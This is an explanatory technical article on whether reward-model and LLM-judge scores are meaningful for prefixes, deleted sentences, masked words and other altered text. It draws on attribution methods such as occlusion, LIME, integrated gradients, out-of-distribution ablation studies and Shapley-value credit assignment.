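# Are reward model and judge scores meaningful on partial, ablated or unusual text?

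## Reward models, judges and the kinds of altered text they are asked to score

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of chatbot training. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models are one kind of evaluator, meaning any model that scores text. Another kind is the LLM judge, a general large language model (LLM) that a developer prompts to grade an answer or choose the better of two.

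Reward models and judges normally score whole answers, but researchers also give them unfinished answers, answers with a sentence removed, and single words. Researchers do this to find out which passage led to a score, to steer a language model while it is still writing, or to test how easily the scores go wrong. Whether these scores are meaningful depends first on what the reward model or judge learned to score.

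### Training on pairs of complete responses

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. Its developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number. They then train the model on people's choices between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and these were always whole responses, not fragments. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a winner and a loser.

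To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. During training, $y_w$ is the response that the person actually chose, and the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

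$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred text 1 point higher than the other, 0.13 when it scores it 2 points higher, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point lower. Training reduces this loss, so it widens the gaps that agree with people's choices and reverses those that do not. Disagreement between people limits how well the scores can match their choices. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of the contractors whose data they were trained on.

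### The arbitrary zero point

Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If every response to prompt $x$ gains the same constant $C(x)$, the constant cancels:

$$[r(x, y_w) + C(x)] - [r(x, y_l) + C(x)] = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

The constant can differ for each prompt. Suppose two answers to a question about bread score 3 and 2, and two answers to a question about tax score 1 and 0. A reward model that gave the bread answers −47 and −48 and kept the tax scores the same would have exactly the same loss. A score of 3 therefore does not show that a bread answer is good, or that it is better than a tax answer that scores 1. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define two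 reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions predict identical preferences.

Developers can still fix a zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by the same amount so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0, but this did not remove the offsets between prompts. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models, and the median of several scores is meaningless if each model has its own constant. They therefore added a small penalty on the square of $r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l)$, which pulls the midpoint of each training pair's scores towards zero. With this penalty, zero roughly marks the middle of the pairs that people compared for a prompt, but it still doesn't correspond to any fixed level of quality.

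When a researcher compares a response with a shortened version of itself under the same prompt, both scores include the same constant, so the difference between them doesn't depend on it. But if the researcher deletes the prompt, the two scores include different constants, and the loss doesn't constrain how those constants relate.

### What judges and process reward models score

An LLM judge, in its basic form, is a language model prompted to evaluate text, with no scoring layer or special training. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the method as combining the material to be evaluated with a context, usually a prompt template, and taking the model's output as the evaluation. The output can be a score (say, from 1 to 10), a yes or no, a choice between two responses, or a selection from a list. The instructions set the scale, so a 7 out of 10 has at least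 a stated meaning. They can also specify that a text is a fragment, whereas a standard reward model takes no grading instructions. However, Gu and colleagues warn that minor changes to the prompt can change the result.

Process reward models score the steps of a solution, typically in mathematics. They learn from a label at the end of each step, usually correct, neutral or incorrect (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). An unfinished solution is therefore a normal input, provided it stops at the end of a step. However, the label only rates whether that step is sound, and Lambert notes that a correct step does not necessarily put the solution on the right path. Each label applies to a single step rather than a pair, so the model outputs a probability, which has no arbitrary zero. The same is true of classifiers trained on labels for single texts, such as detectors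 of toxic language.

### One response, seven alterations

A response to the prompt "Why does bread rise?" might read, "Yeast in the dough feeds on sugar. It gives off carbon dioxide. Stretchy gluten traps the gas, so the loaf swells." Experiments on reward models and judges alter responses like this one in roughly seven ways.

| Alteration | What the evaluator receives |
|---|---|
| Prefix | Yeast in the dough feeds on sugar. It gives off |
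| Deleted sentence | Yeast in the dough feeds on sugar. Stretchy gluten traps the gas, so the loaf swells. |
| Masked words | Yeast in the dough feeds on \_\_\_\_. It gives off \_\_\_\_ \_\_\_\_. Stretchy gluten traps the gas, so the loaf swells. |
| Spliced text | Yeast in the dough feeds on sugar. Baking powder fizzes when it gets wet. Stretchy gluten traps the gas, so the loaf swells. |
| Single word | Yeast |
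| Missing question | The full response, with no prompt before it |
| Rewrite | Yeast eats the dough's sugar and releases carbon dioxide. Elastic gluten holds the gas in, and the loaf expands. |

The prefix keeps the writer's words unchanged but lacks the ending. A standard reward model computes its score from its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word). In training, that token is usually an invisible marker that ends the response. In the prefix, it is the word "off", a position where the model was never trained to produce a score. A researcher can add the end marker by hand, but the input is then a finished answer that stops mid-sentence rather than one still in progress.

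Deleting the sentence leaves the grammar intact, but "the gas" no longer refers to anything. Masking produces strings of blanks that people rarely write, and splicing produces fluent sentences that do not belong together. A single word is a strange answer to the bread question but a normal one when the question asks for one word. The rewrite is a complete response, but it may change the length or style in ways the researcher did not intend.

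### Off-distribution text

Text is off-distribution for an evaluator when it is unlike the evaluator's training text. Training determines scores only where there is training data. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that training a reward model only on complete responses leaves its scores for partial responses (prefixes) free to take any value.

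A reward model's scores on text unlike its training data depend partly on chance. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and model sizes. The models in each set had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random seeds of their two training stages. On held-out summaries of Reddit posts, their accuracy was nearly identical, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two models from different first-stage runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since several of the 16 may have been about equally good. The models' rankings also drifted further apart as reinforcement learning moved the summaries away from the original data, which is stronger evidence that chance affects the scores. The experiment used only complete texts, so it shows how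 loosely preference data can constrain a score, but not how a deletion or a blank would affect it.

A reward model's biases on ordinary text can also affect how it scores altered text. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, among other things. Almost every cut changes the length of a response as well as its content, so a length bias can affect the score.

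### The expected finished score

For an unfinished response there is a well-defined quantity that a score might be estimating. Let a stated language model $\pi$ write the missing part many times, score each completed text, and take the average. For a prefix $y_{1:k}$ and a continuation $z$, this expected finished score is

$$V_\pi(x, y_{1:k}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{1:k})}\big[\, r(x, y_{1:k}\, z)\, \big]$$

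Reinforcement learning has long used the same idea, called the value function, which is the reward a learner can expect from its current state onward. The definition also covers a response with a gap in the middle, if $\pi$ can fill gaps.

The expected finished score depends on $\pi$, the language model that continues the prefix. If a strong model's completions of the bread prefix average 3 and a weak model's average 1, the expected score differs by 2 even though the prefix and the reward model are the same. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) therefore separates this expectation from the intrinsic quality of a prefix. The expectation is also of the evaluator's own score, with all the evaluator's biases, so even a perfect estimate of it would not be an estimate of how good the finished answer will be for a reader.

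### Four readings of a score

Suppose that a reward model gives the full bread response 3.0 and the version without its middle sentence 1.8. A researcher might draw four conclusions from this:

- **Description of the evaluator:** this reward model's output drops by 1.2 when that sentence goes.
- **Grade for the text shown:** the shortened answer is worse, and about 77% of people would prefer the full one.
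- **Credit for the missing part:** the sentence about carbon dioxide was worth 1.2.
- **Forecast of the finished response:** if a language model filled the gap, the completed answers would average 1.8.

The description is true once someone has run the model, however odd the input. A general claim, such as that a reward model gives low scores to a certain topic, needs more support. The pattern has to hold across many prompts and wordings, and on ordinary responses too if the claim extends to them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) is mostly descriptive in this way, comparing ten reward models by their scores for one-word answers.

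Checking a reward model's or judge's scores on altered text requires human judgments of the same comparisons on the same text, and these are scarce. Rashid and colleagues point out that people find partial texts hard to compare and that most preference datasets contain no comparisons of this kind. Rewrites are easier to check because a rewrite is a complete answer, so people can compare it with the original in the usual way.

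A high forecast for the bread prefix can be correct even though the prefix would get a low grade as an answer, because it is a good start. The direct way to test a forecast is to generate completions of the fragment with a specified language model, score them, and compare their average score with the fragment's score. Nikulkov instead uses the completions already in a preference dataset, and checks whether the prefix score equals the final score on average, whether the squared error shrinks as the prefix grows, and whether the remaining error is uncorrelated with the prefix score. A reward model that Nikulkov had trained to forecast did well on the squared-error check, and its bias faded towards the end of a response. It failed the correlation check, so its scores were only approximate expectations.

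A correlation between partial and final scores is weaker evidence. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that, on 50 prompts, this correlation rises steadily over the course of a response. Some rise is inevitable because the partial text gradually becomes the final text. A correlation across prompts can also come from the arbitrary constant $C(x)$ if both scores contain it.

It is difficult to attribute a score change to the deleted information because a deletion changes several things at once. The bread response lost a fact, but it also became shorter and now refers to a gas that it never introduces. To isolate the effect of the fact, a researcher can delete an irrelevant sentence of the same length for comparison, or insert a false sentence and check that removing it raises the score. A researcher can also try different replacements for the deleted sentence. If the drop of 1.2 shrinks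 to 0.3 with a harmless replacement, most of the original drop came from the gap in the text rather than the lost information.

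## Masking and deleting words to explain text classifiers

Researchers also delete text to explain the decisions of classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Classifiers are easier to study than reward models because each text has a correct label and the output is a probability. Experiments on them show fairly directly what happens when a deletion produces text unlike the training data.

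Ablation means removing part of an input to see how the output changes. An attribution method uses such changes to give each word a number, meant to show how much that word affected the output. Every method described here compares the original text with a baseline, which is a reference input where some or all of the words are absent. The methods differ mainly in which baseline they use.

### Occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients

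Occlusion, or leave-one-out, deletes one word at a time. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the importance of word $x_i$ as

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $y$ is the label that the classifier predicts for the full text $x$, $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives that label, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" a 90% probability of being positive. If removing "wonderful" lowers the probability to 40%, the importance of "wonderful" is 0.5. If removing "thin" raises it to 97%, the importance of "thin" is −0.07. The baseline in each case is the review with that one word missing. Occlusion can overlook words that duplicate each other, because a review that calls the acting both "wonderful" and "superb"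 may still be classified as positive after either word is removed.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes several words at once and works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the text (5,000, say), deleting a random number of randomly chosen words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original text and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls, so that lightly altered copies count most.
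4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, using only a handful of words. The coefficients are the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high importance to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. The classifier was relying on a pattern in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Because this classifier used only which words a message contained, deleting "Posting" still left an ordinary input. A sentence with half its words missing is a much stranger input for a model that reads words in order.

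Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fades the whole text in from a baseline instead of deleting words. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline's numbers $x'$ to the real input's numbers $x$, and adds up how strongly the output $F$ responds to each number on the way:

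$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients uses the whole path because the gradient at the input alone can be misleading. Suppose the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a single input goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input seems irrelevant. But the gradient averages 0.5 over the path from 0 to 2, so integrated gradients gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

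Completeness also makes the attributions depend on the baseline, because they must add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the attributions add up to approximately the output itself. For text they use all-zero embeddings. They acknowledge that this is not a valid text input, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Shapley values, which average a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts, also need a baseline to replace the absent parts.

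### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Different attribution methods often pick out different words in the same text. To compare them, researchers ablate the text again, this time using the words that each method chose. Let $e$ mark the words to keep, let $\text{Replace}(x, e)$ be the text with all other words removed, and let $\hat{y}$ be the label predicted for the full text. Sufficiency keeps only the words that the method rated important:

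$$\text{Suff}(f, x, e) = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f\big(\text{Replace}(x, e)\big)_{\hat{y}}$$

Comprehensiveness uses the same subtraction, but $e$ now keeps everything except the important words:

$$\text{Comp}(f, x, e) = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f\big(\text{Replace}(x, e)\big)_{\hat{y}}$$

A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the chosen words alone produce nearly the same prediction, and high comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the predicted probability sharply. If "wonderful" on its own gets a probability of 88%, its sufficiency in the film review is 0.02. If the review without it gets 40%, its comprehensiveness is 0.5. In practice, researchers average over several cut-offs, keeping 5% to 50% of the words for sufficiency and 50% to 95% for comprehensiveness.

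Both measures run the classifier on ablated text. If the classifier's output on such text is unreliable, so are the explanation and the test of the explanation.

### Five replacement methods

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five methods of "removing" a word, which differ in what they put in its place.

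| Replacement method | What happens to the removed word |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The word keeps its position, but the rest of the network cannot draw on it |
| Marginalising | A language model fills the gap in several ways, and the classifier's predictions are combined |
| Mask token | A special blank symbol takes the word's place |
| Slicing out | The word disappears and the later words move up |
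| Zero vector | Zeros take the place of the word's embedding |

Hase and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that developers often turn into classifiers. For each of two tasks, they trained ten copies of each model, changing only the random seed. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The SST-2 task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. The choice of tokens did not depend on the replacement method, so they took differences in accuracy between methods as a sign of how off-distribution each kind of altered text was.

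Attention masks and mask tokens did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points with BERT and 5.48 with RoBERTa. On SST-2, the largest gaps were 2.42 and 4.72 points. Zero vectors, the baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, did up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens when BERT classified film reviews. Mask tokens had an advantage because BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to predict the words that mask tokens replaced.

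Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is odd, because it is the only one of the five that fills the gaps with plausible words. Part of the reason may be that Hase and colleagues tried only one random set of tokens to remove from each text, because marginalising is slow. For the other four methods, they drew ten sets and took the majority prediction. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of how strange the text is. If a language model replaces "wonderful" with "dreadful", the new review is normal text, but the classifier will probably not predict the original label.

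### Why an unfamiliar baseline matters

The usual objection to ablation is that when a model gets worse after words or pixels are removed, we can't tell whether it lost information it needed or is reacting to a strange input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made this case for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on clean images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new classifiers from scratch on images altered the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The altered images therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original drop came from their strangeness.

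ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a test of attribution methods for images. A researcher removes the pixels that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered images, and checks how far its accuracy falls. Integrated gradients and two other common methods did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random, although all three had appeared to work when tested without retraining.

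Hase and colleagues agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but do not think this argument explains why. They point out that, for one trained model, replacing the words is clearly what changed the output. Whether the output would have changed as much if the altered text had been familiar is a question about a different model, trained on different data.

Hase and colleagues' own objection is that an explanation can reflect influences people don't expect. When someone reads that "wonderful" was important, they expect this to reflect what the model learned about the word from its training data. But on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends partly on the random seed and on what Hase and colleagues call the model prior, meaning the tendencies a model has before it learns from the data. These influences then affect the attribution. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially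 misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a BERT model trained to judge single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain its output for "wonderful", a researcher replaces the word with a mask token, which leaves only a mask token as input. This happens for every word in the dictionary, so every explanation subtracts the same number, $f(\text{MASK})$, from the model's output for the word. That input never appeared in training. Suppose two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, both give "wonderful" a 95% probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 50% and the other 90%. The importance of "wonderful" is then 0.45 in one copy and 0.05 in the other, even though both learned the same thing about the word. Each subtraction correctly describes its own model, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about what the model learned.

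### Testing both arguments

A weakness of ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained model is not the one being explained. If accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels carried information that is hard to find elsewhere in the image, but the original model may have relied on something else.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that this matters in practice. They blurred attribution maps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it cannot make a map more informative about how the model works. Yet it improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons with one type of blur and 74 of 81 with another, probably because blurred maps remove pixels in solid patches. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random, retrained accuracy was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered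 and 28% if they formed a single rectangle. Text probably has a similar problem, since neighbouring words can often make up for a few scattered gaps but not for a missing sentence.

Hase and colleagues' argument rests on how much a model's output on altered text depends on chance, which their experiments do not measure directly. They report accuracy across ten seeds, but not how much each word's attribution varies across seeds. The mask token example is also extreme, because the altered input contains nothing the model learned about.

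Feng and colleagues tested less extreme inputs using input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. One question about a passage on Nikola Tesla was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Reduced questions in the reading task averaged 2.27 words. People scored 80.58 on the full questions and 31.72 on the reduced ones.

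These fragments are as off-distribution as most ablated text, but the outputs on them were not arbitrary. Feng and colleagues took 150 inputs they had reduced using one SNLI model and gave them to a second model with a different architecture. The second model predicted the same label 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third expected from guessing among three labels. The two models shared training data but not a random seed, so the data must have influenced their predictions on fragments. SNLI is known to contain words that strongly predict the label, and a model can learn to use them without using the rest of the input.

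This limits Hase and colleagues' argument but doesn't refute it. Fragments of real words can trigger associations that a model learned, which a symbol or pattern that never appeared in training cannot do. Agreement on a label is also a loose standard. Two models can both predict "contradiction", one with 60% probability and the other with 95%, and attributions depend on such differences.

Input reduction also shows that an attribution can describe a model accurately and still look like a bad explanation. Another question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", was about a passage that named both teams' practice grounds. "Broncos" ranked as the least important word by gradient, although the question has no answer without it. Feng and colleagues argue that the fault lies with the model, not the attribution method. The model's confidence stayed at about 0.9 when the word was removed.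 The low attribution for "Broncos" is therefore true of the model and useful to a developer, but it would be a poor guide to which words a reader needs.

### Training on ablated text

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the classifier on ablated text as well as ordinary text. In this counterfactual training, each batch includes a second copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random and its original label unchanged. They tested this with BERT on SNLI, again with ten seeds, for every replacement method except marginalising. Accuracy on ablated text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost vanished. Across six datasets, accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average.

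Scores for the explanations changed too, often for the worse. The table shows results, in percentage points of confidence, for parallel local search, a procedure from the same work that tries up to 1,000 sets of words per text and keeps the best.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, standard training | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, standard training | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
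|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | −1.17 | −3.52 | 72.78 | 47.80 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | −2.04 | −3.66 | 37.72 | 24.07 |

The negative value for SNLI under standard training means that the model was slightly more confident when given only the few words the search selected than when given the whole text. After counterfactual training, it was 14 points less confident with the best few words than with the whole text. Hase and colleagues conclude that the standard models' scores were good partly because off-distribution text makes it easy to find deletions that push confidence to 0 or 1. A search for the best explanation will find such deletions whether or not they reflect what the model learned.

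The change in sufficiency on SNLI supports this conclusion well. Counterfactual training made the model less confident about fragments, even though it rewards predicting the right label from a few words. This is presumably because a few words were often not enough during training. The fall in comprehensiveness is harder to interpret. A model trained on texts with missing words should lose less confidence when important words are removed, which would lower comprehensiveness even if the original scores had contained no artefacts.

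Feng and colleagues also trained models on altered text, but they fine-tuned theirs to be as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs, so that "did" alone would no longer produce a confident answer. Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed, and the average reduced question in the reading task grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

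Hase and colleagues trained their models to give a fragment the label of the full text, while Feng and colleagues trained theirs not to give it any label confidently. Both choices are reasonable, but they lead to different attributions for the same words. Training a model on ablated text therefore requires deciding what it should output for that text.

### Correcting the output of a fixed model

Retraining is expensive, and impossible for people who can only use a model through a company's interface. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) instead correct the model's outputs for missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions when parts of the input are missing. In one of their examples, a classifier detects a brain tumour in a scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are blacked out, although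 the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on ablated and clean inputs.

Their correction, MCal, takes the vector $z$ of raw class scores on an ablated input and replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

They choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction on an ablated input matches the model's prediction on the clean one. The strength of the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so they recommend a separate correction for each level of ablation. They tested the correction on medical images, tables and exam questions, using the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the exam questions. It often reduced the bias more than retraining did, though retraining worked better on the brain scans.

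Sridhar and colleagues take this as evidence that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of a model's outputs. The correction does fix the average, but individual attributions can still be wrong. A model that predicts "healthy" as often on ablated scans as on clean ones may still be calling the wrong scans healthy. Their tests of the explanations themselves are more relevant, and on brain scans, LIME explanations of the corrected model had better sufficiency than those of the original. But measuring sufficiency also involves running the model on ablated inputs, and the correction had trained the model's outputs on such inputs to match its original answers.

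### Agreement between models

If attributions mostly reflected the text, different models should produce similar ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) tested this with eleven large language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Each model answered yes/no questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset. The researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how far the log-odds moved, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

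Agreement between two models is measured here by $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line formula can predict from the other's. When sentences were deleted, the median across pairs of models was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the attributions. Deleting single words instead lowered agreement on attributions to 0.168, while agreement on answers stayed at 0.719. Noise does not explain the 0.451, because repeating the measurements gave an agreement of at least 0.913. Shuffling the attributions gave 0.175.

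Answers agree more than attributions partly because any two competent models give high log-odds when the answer is yes and low log-odds when it is no, which alone produces a high $r^2$. An attribution is the difference between two log-odds for nearly the same prompt, so this effect does not raise its $r^2$. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose answer was yes, the median $r^2$ was 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for attributions. For questions whose answer was no, the medians were 0.407 and 0.429. Where both models were right, attributions agreed considerably more than answers did.

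Attributions agree only moderately across models, and much less for single words. Some of the disagreement may come from models reacting differently to strange text and some from real differences in what they rely on, but the study can't separate the two. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, it was also the most influential sentence for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. For the remaining questions, the two models' most influential sentences matched 47% of the time. Large effects of whole sentences are therefore a safer basis for general claims than small effects of single words.

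### From classifiers to reward models

None of these experiments used a reward model, but much of the reasoning applies. Occlusion works in the same way, with the score in place of the probability:

$$a_i = r(x, y) - r(x, y_{-i})$$

Here $y_{-i}$ is the response $y$ without part $i$. The replacement method still affects the result, and so can the random seed, as it did for Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models. To claim that a reward model learned to reward a sentence, researchers should therefore repeat the deletion with other replacement methods and with reward models trained from other seeds. LLM judges are even closer than reward models to Chlenski and colleagues' experiment, because a judge that chooses between two responses is also a general language model picking one of two answers.

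The advice about baselines does not transfer well to reward models. A classifier has a natural neutral output, such as 50% for each of two labels, but a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so scoring near zero does not make a baseline neutral. If the prompt stays fixed, integrated gradients attributions still sum to the difference in score between the response and a particular baseline response, so they are not shares of the score itself.

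Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure drops in a classifier's probability, which can fall by at most 1. Reward scores have no fixed range, so a drop of 2 may be large for one reward model and trivial for another. The Bradley-Terry formula can convert the drop to a predicted preference between 0 and 1, but that number is only meaningful if the reward model can be trusted to compare a whole response with a damaged one.

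The best replacement methods may not carry over to reward models either. Many reward models start from language models that were trained to predict the next word, without mask tokens, so a mask token would be further from their training data than from BERT's.

MCal's correction changes less when a model outputs a single score than when it outputs scores for several classes. Applied to a reward model, it would replace the score of a shortened response with $w\,r(x, y_{-i}) + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are two fixed numbers. If $w$ is positive and every deletion removes the same share of the text, the correction only rescales the drops in score and shifts them all by the same amount, so it cannot change the order of the sentences' attributions.

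The most important difference between text classifiers and reward models is what counts as the right output for altered text. A positive film review is still positive with a few words missing, so Hase and colleagues could reuse its label. Removing a sentence from a response usually makes it worse, and the original preference between it and another response may no longer hold. Training a reward model on ablated responses would therefore require new human judgments. The same problem affects reward models trained on prefixes, where developers often apply the judgment of the finished text to the unfinished one.

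New judgments would still not isolate the value of the missing information. A classifier's reaction to broken grammar is an artefact that training can remove, because grammar doesn't affect whether a review is positive, but people reading a chatbot's answer do care about its grammar. If people graded the bread answer without its middle sentence, many would mark it down both for the lost fact and for the unexplained "gas", and a reward model that had learned perfectly from their grades would do the same.

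## Dividing a reward among parts of a response with Shapley values

Occlusion gives each part of a response a number to help people understand the score. Developers want similar numbers for training, because in RLHF the reward model scores only the finished response. A high score for a long answer doesn't show which sentences made it good. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward spread across the response is easier to learn from than a single score at the end.

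Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a response earned the reward, and it gets harder as responses get longer. Chenchen Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts a typical RLHF response at about 500 tokens, a solution to a hard competition math problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more, and an AI agent's work on a long task at 100,000 to 500,000 or more. With a single score at the end of such a task, dozens of correct steps get the same penalty as one wrong step near the start.

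### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can share what its members earn together. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Treat the $N$ parts of a response as players, and let $v(S)$ be what a set of parts $S$ would earn without the others. Game theorists call $v$ the value function, though it is not the value function of reinforcement learning. Now add the parts one at a time in some order, and note how much $v$ rises when part $i$ joins. The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average rise over all possible orders:

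$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{P} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all parts, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$.

The averaging solves the problem that leave-one-out has with duplicates. Suppose sentences A and B state the same fact, and stating it once is enough to earn a score of 1. Then $v$ is 0 for the empty response and 1 for A alone, B alone or both. Removing either sentence leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives both sentences zero credit. With the Shapley value, A gets 1 and B gets 0 when A is added first, and the reverse when B is added first, so each sentence gets an average of 1/2.

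Shapley values add up to $v(\mathcal{P}) - v(\emptyset)$, a property called efficiency, because every order of adding parts starts with nothing and ends with the whole response. Only Shapley values combine efficiency with three other properties: parts that contribute equally get equal credit, a part that never changes $v$ gets none, and a part's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of its credits in each game. These properties guarantee that the method divides $v$ consistently, but not that $v(S)$ is the right number for an incomplete response.

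Some methods use the Shapley name but leave out the averaging. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) divides a reward among AI agents that work as a team. It credits each worker agent with the drop in reward from removing that agent, which is leave-one-out, but presents these credits as approximate Shapley values. Under this method, two agents that duplicated each other's work would both get no credit.

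### Scoring subsets with SCAR

The best-known use of Shapley values on single responses is SCAR, short for Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards, which Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *SCAR*. It divides a response into units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences depending on the length of the response. To find the value of a subset $S$, it keeps the units in $S$ in their original positions, fills the other positions with empty spaces, and runs the reward model on the result:

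$$v(S) = r(x, y_S), \qquad v(\emptyset) = 0$$

SCAR then calculates a Shapley value for each unit and gives it as a reward at the end of that unit. A setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the reward arrives this way, and the rest arrives at the end of the response. Cao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8 for two of their tasks and 1 for the third.

The bread response has three sentences and so eight subsets. SCAR fixes the value of the empty subset, and the reward model has to score the other seven. Only the full response resembles the text in the model's training data. One of the others is the sentence "It gives off carbon dioxide" with blanks on either side.

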